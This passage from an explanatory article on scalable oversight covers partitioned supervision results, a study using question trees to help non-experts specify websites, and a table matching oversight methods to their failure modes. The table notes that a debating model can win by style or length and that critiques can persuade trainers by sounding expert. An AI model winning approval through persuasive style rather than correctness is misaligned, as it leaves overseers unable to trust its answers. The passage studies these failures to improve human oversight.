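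| Test | Known answers only | Ruled-out options only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 496 financial reports | 19.4% ± 7.1 | 10.8% ± 16.5 | 18.0% ± 6.5 |
| 3,269 financial reports | 21.7% ± 2.9 | 26.6% ± 5.9 | 22.6% ± 2.6 |
| Medical abstracts | 70.4% ± 1.0 | 68.8% ± 1.1 | 69.7% ± 0.7 |

For the smaller set of financial reports, ruled-out options alone gave an estimate too uncertain to use. They worked much better for the medical abstracts, where the model was more accurate and had fewer categories to choose from. In all three tests, combining both kinds of label gave the most precise estimate.

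The researchers created the specialists' replies from answers they already had, without involving any analysts or doctors, so every reply was correct. Real specialists would make mistakes, and probably more of them on cases at the edge of their field.

The researchers also used ruled-out options to guide two systems that search automatically for better ways of organising a model's work. The resulting workflows beat hand-designed ones on science questions, mathematics problems and medical abstracts. But the researchers scored the candidate workflows in two ways and reported whichever worked better, which inflates the result. The search changed how the system used the model but not the model's parameters, so the results are only indirect evidence about training a model in this way.

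The method works only with a fixed list of options, so it could help measure how well a model assigns patients to hospital departments, but not how well it writes to the man with the tight chest.

### Answering small questions before the work begins

Checking finished work may be harder than saying what it should contain. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (February 2026), Zhou, Xi and colleagues tried to help people without software expertise specify a website.

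The user starts with a sentence such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". A model turns this into a tree of requirements, with branches for topics such as core functions, business rules and design. At the end of each branch, it gives the user a few questions to answer by choosing or ranking options, or by replying "don't care" or "don't know". It summarises the answers and revises the rest of the tree to fit them. When it has covered every branch, another model writes a full requirements document.

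Zhou and colleagues measured what share of a target list of requirements each document met.

| Model writing the document | No questions | Ordinary conversation | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline result is a 54% improvement for Gemini when using the tree instead of ordinary conversation. Compared with asking no questions, the tree's improvement was 19% for Gemini and less than 4% for Claude.

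In these 37 test cases, a language model, DeepSeek-R1, simulated the non-expert user. It knew the target requirements, which language models had written. A judge model scored the documents. The only real user in the interactive tests was one hired non-expert, who worked through ten cases. The documents improved as this person answered more questions. Human judges also scored some of the finished websites and preferred those built with the tree.

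The users' replies can train the model that asks the questions. Zhou and colleagues penalised the model for the share of its questions that received the reply "don't care", which raised the average score from 0.527 to 0.536. Adding rewards for how closely the result matched the target, a stand-in for an expert's judgement, raised it to 0.559. These users were also simulated. A real user might say "don't care" about something that turns out to be essential, such as how the site stores passwords, and the model would learn to stop asking about it.

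Zhou and colleagues warn that the method can build on an early misunderstanding, and they say it is not intended for safety-critical work. The method helps people who have trouble saying what they want, which is a different problem from not knowing what is medically right.

### Choosing a method and knowing when to stop

| Situation | Method to try | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A long answer contains claims that the trainer can check one by one | Split it, and show evidence without the AI's verdict | Every claim is true but something essential is missing |
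| The trainer could confirm a fault but might not find it | Critiques from several different models | The trainer accepts objections that only sound expert |
| The trainer can follow an argument between two clear alternatives | Debate, followed by independent votes from several judges | One side wins by style or length |
| A program or an experiment can test the result | A formal or experimental check | The test answers a different question |
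| Each specialist can judge only one option on a fixed list | Partitioned supervision | Too few labels, or specialists who rule out correct answers |
| The trainer knows what they want but can't write it down | A tree of small questions | The trainer doesn't know which requirements matter |

Before using any of these methods in training, the developer should rerun the planted-error test with trainers who are using the method. Trainers' overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether the method helps. A physician who accepts every answer from a model that is right 75% of the time will also be right 75% of the time. But she approves correct and wrong answers equally often, so the margin between the two approval rates, $t-f$, is zero and the model can learn nothing from her marks. The developer should compare this margin with and without the method, and repeat the test as the model and the physicians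 change.

The developer should stop training on human judgement for a type of task when no form of help keeps the margin clearly above zero, or when physicians can reach a verdict only by trusting the model or its critic. Weak-to-strong generalisation might still let the model improve when trained on poor labels, but nobody would know whether it had improved without an independent check. For advice about chest pain, the developer could go back to the last version that passed its held-out check and train further only on cases with a confirmed diagnosis, even if collecting enough of them takes months.
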